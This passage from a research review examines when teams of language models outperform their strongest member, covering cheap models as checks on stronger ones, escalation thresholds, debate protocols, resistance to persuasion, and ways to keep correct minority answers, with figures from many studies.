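| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| MATH-500 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

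The MATH-500 team had little chance of beating its best member. The three weaker models could add at most 5.5 points to that member's score, but they pulled the team's average 22.5 points below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the weaker models could add far more, and the team needed to cover only 38% of the distance from its average score to its highest possible score to match its best member. A plain vote there still did worse than picking a member at random.

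For a pair, the required share is the capability gap divided by the disagreement rate. A weaker model is therefore worth considering when it is nearly as capable as the stronger one or when their right answers overlap little. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) supports choosing members this way. On several benchmarks, teams picked for both ability and different errors beat teams picked for ability alone, but this comparison did not test whether the teams beat their best member.

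Mixing model families helps, but a team is still worth fewer independent members than it contains. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many independent members a team is worth. In teams of up to 30 agents, mixing three families raised this number from 1.12 to 1.34 on hard knowledge questions and from 1.79 to 2.25 on hard mathematics problems.

The team also needs a way to recognize a good contribution without relying on how many members agree with it. A capable judge can do this, and so can the other members if they can check the finding themselves. If the team decides by majority vote, weaker members shouldn't outnumber the strong one, and even a single weak member may add nothing.

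Finally, adding the weaker model has to help more than making another call to the strongest one. Adding Haiku helped more than adding extra copies of Opus, but adding Mistral did not help more than adding a third Llama. A developer should compare the mixed team with its best member run alone and with that member given the whole team's budget, and keep the team only if it beats both.

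## Can a cheap model act as a check on a stronger one?

A weaker model can be useful even if the system never adopts its answers. It can read the stronger model's answer and either approve it or object, and something more reliable can then decide whether the objection is sound. This avoids the main danger of letting the weaker model rewrite the answer itself, which is what the reviewers described earlier did.

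In an invented example, a strong model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A cheap model checking its answers flags 40 of the 100 wrong ones, but also 90 of the 900 right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 810 | 870 |

The check is four times as likely to flag a given wrong answer as a given right one, but right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so only 31% of the answers it flags are wrong (40 / 130). If the system replaced every flagged answer with a different one, it would lose 90 right answers and fix at most 40 wrong ones. Its score would fall from 900 to 850 or lower.

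If the system instead runs a reliable test on the 130 flagged answers, the 90 right answers pass and the 40 wrong ones fail. If the strong model then fixes half of the errors on a second attempt, the score rises to 920. The system runs 3.25 tests for each error it finds, compared with 10 if it picked answers at random. This is worthwhile if the value of finding 40 errors exceeds the cost of 130 tests and 1,000 checks by the cheap model. Testing the other 870 answers as well would take 14.5 tests for each additional error found.

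In general, the odds that an objection is sound are

(wrong answers / right answers) × (share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged)

or (100 / 900) × (40% / 10%) = 4 to 9 in the example. If the strong model improved to 980 right answers and the check stayed the same, it would flag 8 errors and 98 right answers, and only 7.5% of its objections would be sound.

### Accept, reject or escalate

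Many checks produce a score instead of a flag. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system should do with a score between 0 and 1. The system can accept the answer, reject it, or send it to a strong check, such as a person or a full test, and follow that check's result.

The best policy provably needs only two thresholds if the scores are calibrated probabilities that an answer is right. The system rejects answers scoring below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and escalates the rest.

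The reason is simple. Let a strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost *a*, and rejecting a right answer cost *b*. For an answer with score *w*, the expected costs are

- *a*(1 − *w*) for accepting it
- *bw* for rejecting it
- 1 for escalating it

The system should accept the answer, reject it or escalate it to the strong model, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs as much as 10 strong checks (*a* = 10) and rejecting a right one costs as much as 4 (*b* = 4). The system should then accept answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.9, reject those below 0.25 and escalate the rest. If neither mistake costs more than two strong checks, escalating is never the cheapest option.

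A useful check needs scores that are *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. A check that gave all 1,000 answers in the invented example a score of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

Because real scores may be badly calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also developed a procedure that doesn't rely on calibration. It adjusts the thresholds whenever a strong check shows that they let through too many mistakes. It also sends the strong check a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject, because the cheap check's confident mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed. On average, the procedure keeps both kinds of mistake close to chosen limits, but it may exceed a limit on hard questions and stay below it on easy ones.

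In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and the strong check was a program that compared the move with the solution.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both mistakes limited to 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both limited to 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limited to 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
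| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The policy with a 1% limit solved almost as many puzzles as checking every move, with 46% fewer strong checks. The first two strong checks per puzzle helped far more than the last two.

The policy saved less on the hardest competition mathematics problems, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. On these problems, the cheap check scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 74% of the time, down from 88% on easy problems. Cheap checks may therefore save the least on the problems where the answering model makes the most errors.

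These results are probably better than a real system would achieve, because both strong checks had access to the right answer. They also don't show how well a weaker model can check a stronger one, because "weak" here refers to the reliability of the check. DeepSeek-Chat is probably better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini, whose work it checked.

### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to spot

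Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. The judging model didn't see the right answer, and it wrote out its reasoning before marking the solution correct or incorrect.

Verifiers rejected fewer wrong solutions from stronger authors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. At that lower rate, 83 of the 100 errors in the invented example would pass without an objection. The comparison used only problems that every author sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't due to strong authors failing on harder problems.

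Weak authors more often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong author may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong. A separate model searched the solutions for surface errors and found fewer as the authors improved. Some of a strong author's recorded errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, in which case a verifier would be right to accept the solution.

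Verifiers also accepted slightly more of the strong authors' correct solutions, so they were more lenient with strong authors in general, and their objections weren't necessarily less selective. The larger problem is that so many errors passed without any objection.

Many false alarms occur because the verifier solves the problem itself and compares the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongly rejected solutions involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. An objection from a weaker model may mean only that it got a different answer, which is poor evidence that a much stronger model is wrong.

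A stronger verifier doesn't always help more than a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong solutions. The two were about equally useful when the model that wrote the solutions was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard, but mostly because neither helped much. When that model was strong, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. A company could use the cheaper verifier in these cases, but it might do just as well without one.

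The opposite arrangement, where a strong model checks a cheap model's answers, looks more promising. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points.

### Can a model criticize answers it couldn't have given?

A critic that has to point to a specific error may do better than one that only gives a verdict. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered each other's questions and criticized the answers. GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all eight, judged the answers and the criticism.

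| Model | Its answers that GPT-5.4 judged correct | Its verdicts as a critic that GPT-5.4 agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 95.3% |

Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. That would be a strong reason to use cheap models as checks, but the figures probably measure only how often an objection is sound. The paper also reports each critic's F1 score, which combines the share of its objections that are sound with the share of errors it finds. For all eight models, this score is within about 0.001 of 2*A* / (1 + *A*), where *A* is the agreement rate in the table. That happens when the critic and GPT-5.4 almost never agree on one of the two verdicts, for example because the sample contains only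 answers that the critic objected to.

If so, GPT-3.5 was nearly always right when it objected, but we can't tell how many errors it missed. It was also easier to object correctly than in the invented example, because about 35% of all the answers were wrong.

The critics missed some errors. Of 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question where both answers had survived criticism, 160 contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs was wrong. Pairs from the four strongest models almost never conflicted, but that is weaker evidence that those answers were right, because strong models often make the same mistakes.

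Weak models also did well at the narrower task of judging a specific allegation of error after reading a debate about it. Even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually agreed with human experts. Replacing the humans with any one of the eight models barely changed the final ranking, although the ranked models differed so much in ability that their order was easy to preserve. Weak models can still make mistakes on this task. In one published example, the answer's author conceded its errors, and GPT-3.5 explained that the criticism was valid but then chose the verdict that the criticism was wrong.

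### Several weak checks

A system can also use several cheap models as checks and flag an answer only when they agree. Suppose two independent checks each have the rates from the invented example. If both had to object, they would flag 16 errors and 9 right answers, so 64% of the flags would be sound, but they would miss 84 errors. If one objection were enough, they would flag 64 errors and 171 right answers, and only 27% of the flags would be sound. Real checks will do worse to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

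*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) had a model write 16 answers to each question. Small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash then checked each answer several times and approved or rejected it, following different instructions each time, such as checking the logic or going through the solution step by step. The system picked the answer with the most approvals. A mistaken objection does less harm here than when the system adopts the weaker model's answer, because the replacement answer also comes from the stronger model and may be right too.

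In the table, the score before the arrow comes from picking the author's most common answer, with no verifiers. The score after it comes from picking the answer with the most approvals.

| Author | Mathematics | General knowledge | Graduate science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.0 → 26.0 | 25.7 → 36.7 | 32 → 36 | 46 → 59 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 70.3 → 72.7 | 71.7 → 72.3 | 45 → 49 | 84 → 88 |
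| GPT-4o | 77.3 → 76.3 | 76.3 → 75.7 | 59 → 59 | 95 → 92 |

In tests by Lifshitz and colleagues, the verifiers helped Gemini-1.5-Pro, a stronger author than they were, on all four tasks. They didn't help GPT-4o on any, and they helped the weak Mistral-7B most. Each test had only 100 to 300 questions, so the small differences could be chance. Still, the GPT-4o result fits the finding that checks become less useful as authors improve. For a strong author, choosing the answer it gives most often may work just as well.

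### Why a sound objection may change nothing

The check has to find the error, and whatever makes the final decision has to act on the objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined both steps on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. One model wrote an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic was as strong as the model it was checking, and a cheap critic would probably miss more errors.

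The rates below come from the paper's counts of the critics' verdicts.

| Author and critic | Judge | Wrong answers the critic objected to | Right answers the critic objected to | Objections that were sound | Did the critic help the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 1% | 97% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 92% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 5% | 85% | Yes |
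| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 4% | 83% | No clear effect |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 63% | 16% | 67% | No clear effect |

Even these critics let through 22–53% of the wrong answers. In 85–100% of the cases the researchers reviewed, the critic accepted the author's framing, such as its proposed rule for a puzzle, and checked the answer only against that framing. A critic that reads the author's explanation first may therefore repeat the author's mistake. The researchers used Claude Opus to classify the transcripts and hadn't compared its labels with human ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

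The gpt-oss critic's objections were mostly sound, but they didn't help the judge. For example, one program printed 4 for an input of 0 when it should have printed 1. The critic pointed to that input but wrongly claimed the program would print 0. The judge replied that the program handled 0 as a special case, which it didn't, and declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. The judges that benefited from a critic almost always checked for themselves. In one case, the critic argued that a program accepted impossible inputs, and the judge confirmed this by working through a new example.

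Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The first condition would rule out most cheap critics when a strong model makes the final decision. But neither condition held in either of the pairs where the critic didn't help, so the study can't show that both are necessary. A judge that checks every objection could still benefit from a weaker critic that sometimes notices something the judge missed.

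In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether it saw only the critic's first objection or a longer debate. A system can therefore ask for one objection and use the rest of its budget to check it.

A model in the author role may also ignore sound objections, as in the earlier comparison of a dedicated reviewer with group approval in *Precise but Uncoupled*. All the roles used the same model, so the results show what happens to an objection but not how well a weaker model would perform as a critic.

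| | Dedicated reviewer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repairs guided by criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The group acted on sound criticism far more often, but it also gave in to false alarms more often. At the group's rates, 130 flags like those in the invented example would lead to about 11 repaired errors and about 26 changed right answers. At the dedicated reviewer's rates, they would lead to 2 repaired errors and 7 changed right answers, so both would lower the score. When most objections are unsound, getting the author to listen more is therefore no substitute for testing them.

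Requiring the author to acknowledge the criticism reduced the share of useful criticism that changed the next answer from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The author could acknowledge the criticism in a sentence without changing its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the author's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, although the author still acted on only 22.7% of the useful criticism.

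### When to run a test, get a second opinion or ask a person

If running code can settle an objection, the system should do that before asking any model for an opinion. The gpt-oss critic gave the wrong output for an input of 0, but running the program on that input would still have exposed the error. A cheap model acting as a check should therefore have to name a failing input, a broken step or a source that contradicts the answer, rather than only give a verdict, so that the system has something specific to test.

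When there is no such test, a second strong model can judge the specific claim or answer the question without seeing the first model's solution. The case deserves more scrutiny if the two strong models disagree. If they agree, the objection is less likely to be right, but two strong models can make the same mistake.

Having a person review flagged answers is worthwhile when an undetected error would cost more than the reviews needed to find one. If each review costs $20, reviewing the 130 flags in the invented example costs $65 per error found. Suppose instead that the author gets 98% of answers right, and the check flags 17% of its errors and 5% of its right answers. Finding an error then takes about 15 reviews and costs about $310. That may be worth paying to catch an error in a medical dose or a large payment, but not in a routine summary.

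The system should also run its strong check, whichever one it uses, on a random sample of the unflagged answers. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 errors are in unflagged answers, and reviewing only flagged answers would never reveal them. If errors are about as common in the sample as in the flagged answers, the cheap check isn't helping to find them, and the money is better spent on random checks.

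## Which protocols keep a correct minority answer alive, and at what cost?

A group can protect minority answers before its members talk, while they talk, or when it counts their votes. The value of each protocol depends on how many wrong majority answers it replaces with right ones (*rescues*) and how many right majority answers it replaces with wrong ones (*losses*).

Few studies report both numbers. Most also protect whichever answer has the fewest votes, which may come from the strongest model in the group.

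### Saving the first answers

Discussion can eliminate a minority answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, 2026) compared debate with a control in which each model reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds. On non-numeric questions with known answers, debate was only slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers. It also ended in unanimous wrong answers 3.1–7.4 percentage points more often than the control. Once all the models agree on a wrong answer, a selection rule applied afterwards cannot pick the right one unless the system saved it earlier.

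Dissent can disappear quickly. In *AI Consilium* (2026), models played members of clinical panels that voted on a joint report and revised it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an average of 29.7% of panel members rejected the first version, but 99.5% of panels ended in unanimous agreement, after an average of 1.77 rounds. These figures don't show whether the dissenters were right, but a doctor who read only the final report wouldn't know that anyone had objected. Fewer members rejected the first version (7.5%) when the models filled in a structured response instead of writing freely.

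Saving the answers takes almost no extra computation if the models answer independently anyway. The trained selector described earlier uses only such answers. But they help only if one of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from each of three reasoning models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. In 57% of the cases where the most common answer was wrong, no minority answer was right either.

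A system can improve these odds by starting with more varied answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers from one model and started a five-member debate with the five that differed most. This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was only about 1 point higher than with a simple vote, at 74.9% for Qwen and 69.5% for Llama, so most of the extra right answers didn't win.

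### Changing what the models see and say

Two cheap changes described earlier can help: removing the labels that show whose answer is whose, and telling models to value dissent.

In *Free-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) use a much stronger instruction. They warn each model that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers, ask it to name the exact errors in the others' reasoning, and forbid it to adopt an answer because most others hold it. A model that can't tell who is right must keep its own answer.

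The test panels combined the weak Qwen1.5-7B with a much stronger model, usually Qwen2.5-72B. With an ordinary vote at the end, the instruction raised average accuracy from 54.1% to 55.7% after one round of debate, but lowered it from 62.7% to 62.5% after two. On one set of mathematics problems, weaker models became too rigid to switch to correct reasoning. When models lacked the knowledge to answer a question, the instruction made them change their answers more or less at random.

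An instruction can also keep an agent dissenting without helping it persuade the others. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven. The dissenting juror was recognizable in every run, but the others didn't change their votes in response to him, and the most common outcome was a hung jury.

Other protocols change which answers the models read, or the order in which they read them. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) passes on only the answers that disagree most, so that repeated majority answers don't drown out the others. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) found that debate works better when the agent with the correct view speaks last. Since nobody knows in advance which agent that is, the proposed method orders speakers by how consistent their answers are. This could help a weaker model that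 consistently gives the right answer, but it would help just as much if that answer were wrong.

### Training models when to give way

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to change the models themselves. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, so each discussion branched. They used some prompts to instruct a model to argue from logic, emotion or authority, and others to instruct it to give in or resist. A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it.

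The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. A reply could score higher by defending a right answer or by giving up a wrong one, and the training data contained equal amounts of both kinds. For comparison, they trained other models on only one of the two kinds. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training | Keeps a right answer when challenged | Adopts a right answer when wrong | Average |
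|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to accept corrections raised the share it accepted by 5 points but lowered the share of right answers it kept by 13 points. Training it only to resist almost stopped it from accepting corrections and didn't help it keep its right answers, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. In the two smaller models, training only to resist raised the share of right answers kept from about 26% to 60%, but the share of corrections accepted fell from about 62% to 21%.

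Balanced training improved both numbers for the 70B model, so it did more than make the model easier or harder to persuade. It also reduced a problem the researchers found when pairing this model with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both models answered independently, then took turns responding, so the model that went first was also the first to read the other's answer and revise its own. The table shows the average accuracy of the two models after the discussion.

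| Questions | 70B model | 8B model revises first | 70B model revises first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Untrained | 74.8% | 68.7% |
| Trivia | Balanced training | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| Commonsense reasoning | Untrained | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| Commonsense reasoning | Balanced training | 77.7% | 78.5% |

On trivia, discussion with the weaker model lowered the stronger model's accuracy when the stronger model revised first. The difference in accuracy between the two orders was 82% as large as the original difference between the models. On commonsense questions, discussion helped in both orders, but less when the stronger model revised first.

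After balanced training, the order in which the models revised mattered much less. But the trained teams did only slightly better than an untrained team using the better order. A developer who knows which model is weaker could get most of the benefit without any training by letting that model revise first.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the trained 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Whether the alternative was right did not significantly improve the prediction. This also suggests a limit to the method, since a strong model trained this way will probably accept a weaker model's right answer if it already gives that answer a substantial probability, and reject it otherwise.

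Later work has mostly trained models on debates. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) included the other models' answers in the training prompts, which improved individual accuracy after debate in seven of eight cases. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained reasoning models to compare competing solutions and revise their own.

Zhu and colleagues trained models to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence that others state. Their argument starts with a model that puts a third of its belief on the right answer and debates copies of itself. On average, a third of the answers it reads will be right, so counting them won't change its belief. If right answers come with twice the confidence of wrong ones, and the model weights answers by confidence, half of the weight will favor the right answer. Its belief should then move from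 a third towards a half.

After this training, debate averaged 75.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 70.9% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 74.3% and 68.5% for a vote among untrained copies. Part of the gain may come from the training improving the models' answers in general. With varied starting answers, training for both accuracy and confidence beat training for accuracy alone by 2.0 and 0.9 points.

These debates were only among copies of one model, so they don't show whether the method works when models express confidence on different scales.

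### Counting earlier answers as well as final ones

Most debates end with a vote on the agents' final answers, but Cui and colleagues score the whole transcript. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points. If the agent keeps that answer in the next round, the answer earns another 10. If the agent switches, its old answer loses 12.5 points and its new one earns 15. Later rounds count for less.

They designed this rule on the assumption that agents usually switch for good reasons. But after one round of debate, an answer gets twice as many points from an agent that held it throughout (30) as from one that just switched to it (15). An agent that switches also leaves 7.5 points with its old answer.

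This scoring rule can still select a right answer that lost its majority during the discussion. If four of five agents start right and two of them switch to the fifth agent's wrong answer, the right answer loses the final vote 3–2 but wins on points, 75 to 60. The rule doesn't help when only one model is right and it persuades nobody. If two others hold the same wrong answer throughout, that answer wins 60 to 30.

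The table shows average accuracy with and without the instruction against conformity.

| Rounds | Instruction | Vote on last answers | Score for whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| One | Against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |
| Two | Ordinary | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| Two | Against conformity | 62.5% | 70.4% |

Scoring added 6.5 to 8.7 points, much more than the instruction did, and it needs no extra model calls. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, which are common in panels of four. Most benchmarks had only 80 questions. The comparison is with other ways of running the debate, not with Qwen2.5-72B alone, and because the panels contained a very weak model, they may still have done worse than their best member.

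### Giving some votes more weight

*ReConcile*, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), weights each model's vote by its stated confidence, adjusted to a common scale, and picks the answer with the highest total. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) finds weighted votes in only 5.2% of the debate systems it surveys, compared with 13.4% that have a judge evaluate the arguments.

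Weighted voting can help a weaker model's minority answer win only if the weights vary from question to question. If three models answer a yes-or-no question and make independent errors, the best weight for a model with accuracy *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), or 1.39 for an accuracy of 80% and 0.85 for 70%. With weights based on overall accuracy, two models with 80% accuracy that agree will therefore always outvote one with 70%, but weights based on confidence in the particular answer could let the weaker model win.

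*Remember and Reweight* (2026) proves a related result for a simple model of debate. If each member of the majority gets a quarter of the usual weight, four members have the influence of one. But this helps only if the majority is less confident when it is wrong, and models that share a misconception may all be confident.

*WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable each model is without an answer key. Some models solve visual puzzles and questions about charts, and others judge the solutions. A statistical method infers each model's error rates from how the answers and judgments agree, then reweights the models. It gives more influence to models that usually agree with the majority, so it may give too little weight to a weaker model that is right only occasionally.

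Cherian and colleagues' method still beat a majority vote by 1.2 to 4.2 points on the multiple-choice puzzles. In one debate, the right answer appeared only after the first round, and reweighting recovered it even though another answer had the highest score. A team of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemma 3 reached 68.1% on one set of puzzles, compared with 63.2% for a vote among repeated answers from GPT-4.1 alone. But each round takes up to 15 model calls if three models act as both solvers and judges. The researchers don't separately count how often correct answers were rescued and how often they were lost.

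### Learning when to overturn the majority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the minority is right after a debate. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were told to act as a rigorous auditor, a balanced analyst and an intuitive challenger. The models answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated for two rounds. They finished split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5%).

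He et al. don't report how accurate each model is on its own, so we can't tell how often the minority was the weakest model. The different instructions also make it hard to separate the effect of a model's ability from that of its role.

They describe each split with 22 features of the debate:

- Ten cover the models' behavior, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning.
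- Four cover the votes, such as how many different answers the models gave at first.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which rates each side's reasoning and looks for errors without seeing the right answer.

LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, uses these features to estimate the probability that the minority is right. The system overturns the majority when this probability exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on different questions, but they used the test predictions to choose a separate threshold for each benchmark.

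| Method | Right overturns | Wrong overturns | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Classifier without GPT-4o's ratings | 32 | 7 | +1.4 points |
| Classifier with all features | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The full classifier gained 30 questions, or 1.71 points. Always picking the right side would have gained 175, or 10 points, so the classifier achieved about 17% of the possible gain. It overturned 22% of the wrong majorities that faced a right minority and 1.8% of the other majorities. GPT-4o overturned 40% of the first group and 18% of the second. Its rate was 2.2 times as high for the first group, but the second group was 2.9 times as large, so it made more wrong overturns than right ones.

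He et al. suggest that the judge failed because it shares the debaters' blind spots, but it may also have done less harm than they report. They count the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong. That would make majorities in split panels right 74.5% of the time and unanimous panels only 74.2%, which is hard to believe. More likely, both sides were wrong in some of the 511 cases, so overturning the majority did no harm there. If that was true of 24 of GPT-4o's 94 wrong overturns, its overturns would have helped as often as they hurt. The classifier's gain would also be slightly larger than reported.

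The choice of thresholds overstates how well the classifier would do on new questions. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, it gained 1.08 points instead of 1.71. On school mathematics, it rescued 11 of 16 correct minority answers and never wrongly overturned the majority. On commonsense questions, it rescued only 3 of 54 and wrongly overturned the majority twice. This is probably because it is easier to tell who is right from an argument about arithmetic than from one about common sense.

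The classifier keeps most of its gain without GPT-4o's ratings. It needs a few hundred splits with known answers for training, and nine answers from the debaters for each question. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.0%, but without the models' individual scores, we don't know whether the best model could have done as well alone.

### Overturning a vote with new evidence

The classifier can only choose between answers that the group already has, whereas Ma and Zhang look for new ones. They start with a vote among 16 answers from one model, then collect eight more attempts. They change the voted answer only if enough of the new attempts agree on a different one, with the minimum set at five, six, seven or eight.

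The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B) on 150 competition mathematics problems. The new attempts were more reasoning by the same model, programs that the same model wrote and the researchers ran, or reasoning by one of the other models.

More reasoning by the same model helped little, because it usually confirmed the original vote. Programs did better. Requiring five of the eight programs to agree rescued 2.81 answers per 100 questions and lost 0.67. Requiring six rescued 2.59 and lost none, while requiring all eight rescued only 1.70.

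Running the programs seems to matter. In a separate test, gpt-oss-20b either had its programs run or predicted what they would print. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points at one setting, though it changed answers on only five distinct questions. The predictions never changed an answer. A program can still run without errors but solve the wrong problem. In 40% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, fewer than six of the eight programs produced a usable answer.

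The two-model tests are more relevant to whether a weaker model's answer should stand by default. In the table, the weaker model's vote stands unless enough of the stronger model's eight answers agree on a different answer.

| Weaker model (default) | Stronger model | Accuracy if 5 of 8 can overrule | Accuracy if 8 of 8 must agree | Stronger model alone, 8 answers | Stronger model alone, 16 answers |
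|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | 76.7% | 69.6% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 86.0% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 84.2% |

Requiring all eight answers to agree keeps the weaker model's right answers, but also almost all of its errors. With R1-8B as the default, this left the pair 12 to 14 points below the stronger model. Voting on the stronger model's eight answers did slightly better than even the looser rule, and it didn't need the 16 answers from R1-8B.

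Only one pair, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, beat its stronger model, and their accuracies are 2.9 points apart. The pair scored 1.8 points higher than Qwen3-30B with 16 answers, but the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to +4.4. So it may be worth keeping the weaker model's vote as the default when the two models are close in accuracy and a modest majority of the stronger model's answers can overrule it. When the gap is 12 points or more, the system should start with the stronger model.

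### Telling the person who decides

A system could attach a *minority report* to its answer instead of automatically overturning the majority. The report would give the dissenting answer, the reason for it and the step on which the models disagree. A person could then decide whether to look further.

None of these studies tests whether such a report helps people make better decisions. A test could use the categories in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), which distinguishes cases where the final decision suppresses a correct minority view from cases where the decision-maker adopts that view against the majority. The test would also have to count cases where a persuasive but wrong dissent leads a person away from a right answer.

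The closest evidence comes from human groups with unequal power. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), an AI system posted counterarguments or rephrased a junior member's private objections for the group. Senior members sometimes ignored its counterarguments, and the researchers warn that this can make the experience worse for the minority. A minority report may have little effect unless the recipient has to respond to it.

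On the data in *Minority Sentinel*, reporting every split to a reader would produce 686 reports for 1,754 questions, and the minority would be right in only 175 of them, about one in four. Suppose the reader sided with half of those 175 minorities and with 10% of the other 511, and that the majority was right in all 511 cases. The net gain would be about 36 correct answers, or one for every 19 reports. If the reader saw only the 48 cases that the classifier flagged, perfect judgment would rescue 39 correct answers, but the other 136 correct minority answers would never reach the reader.

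### Rescues, losses and costs

The studies below used different models, questions and baselines, so comparing the rows doesn't show which remedy works best. Where a study gives only a net change, the number of losses is unknown.

| Remedy | Evidence | Rescue or gain | Harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between saved answers | Zhang and Shrestha, 48 pairs | 1.2 points above the stronger model alone | Included in the net gain | One answer per model, plus questions with known answers for training |
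| Start with varied answers | Zhu and colleagues, copies of one model | A right answer is present in 12–16 points more debates; accuracy about 1 point above a vote | Not reported | Ten starting answers instead of five |
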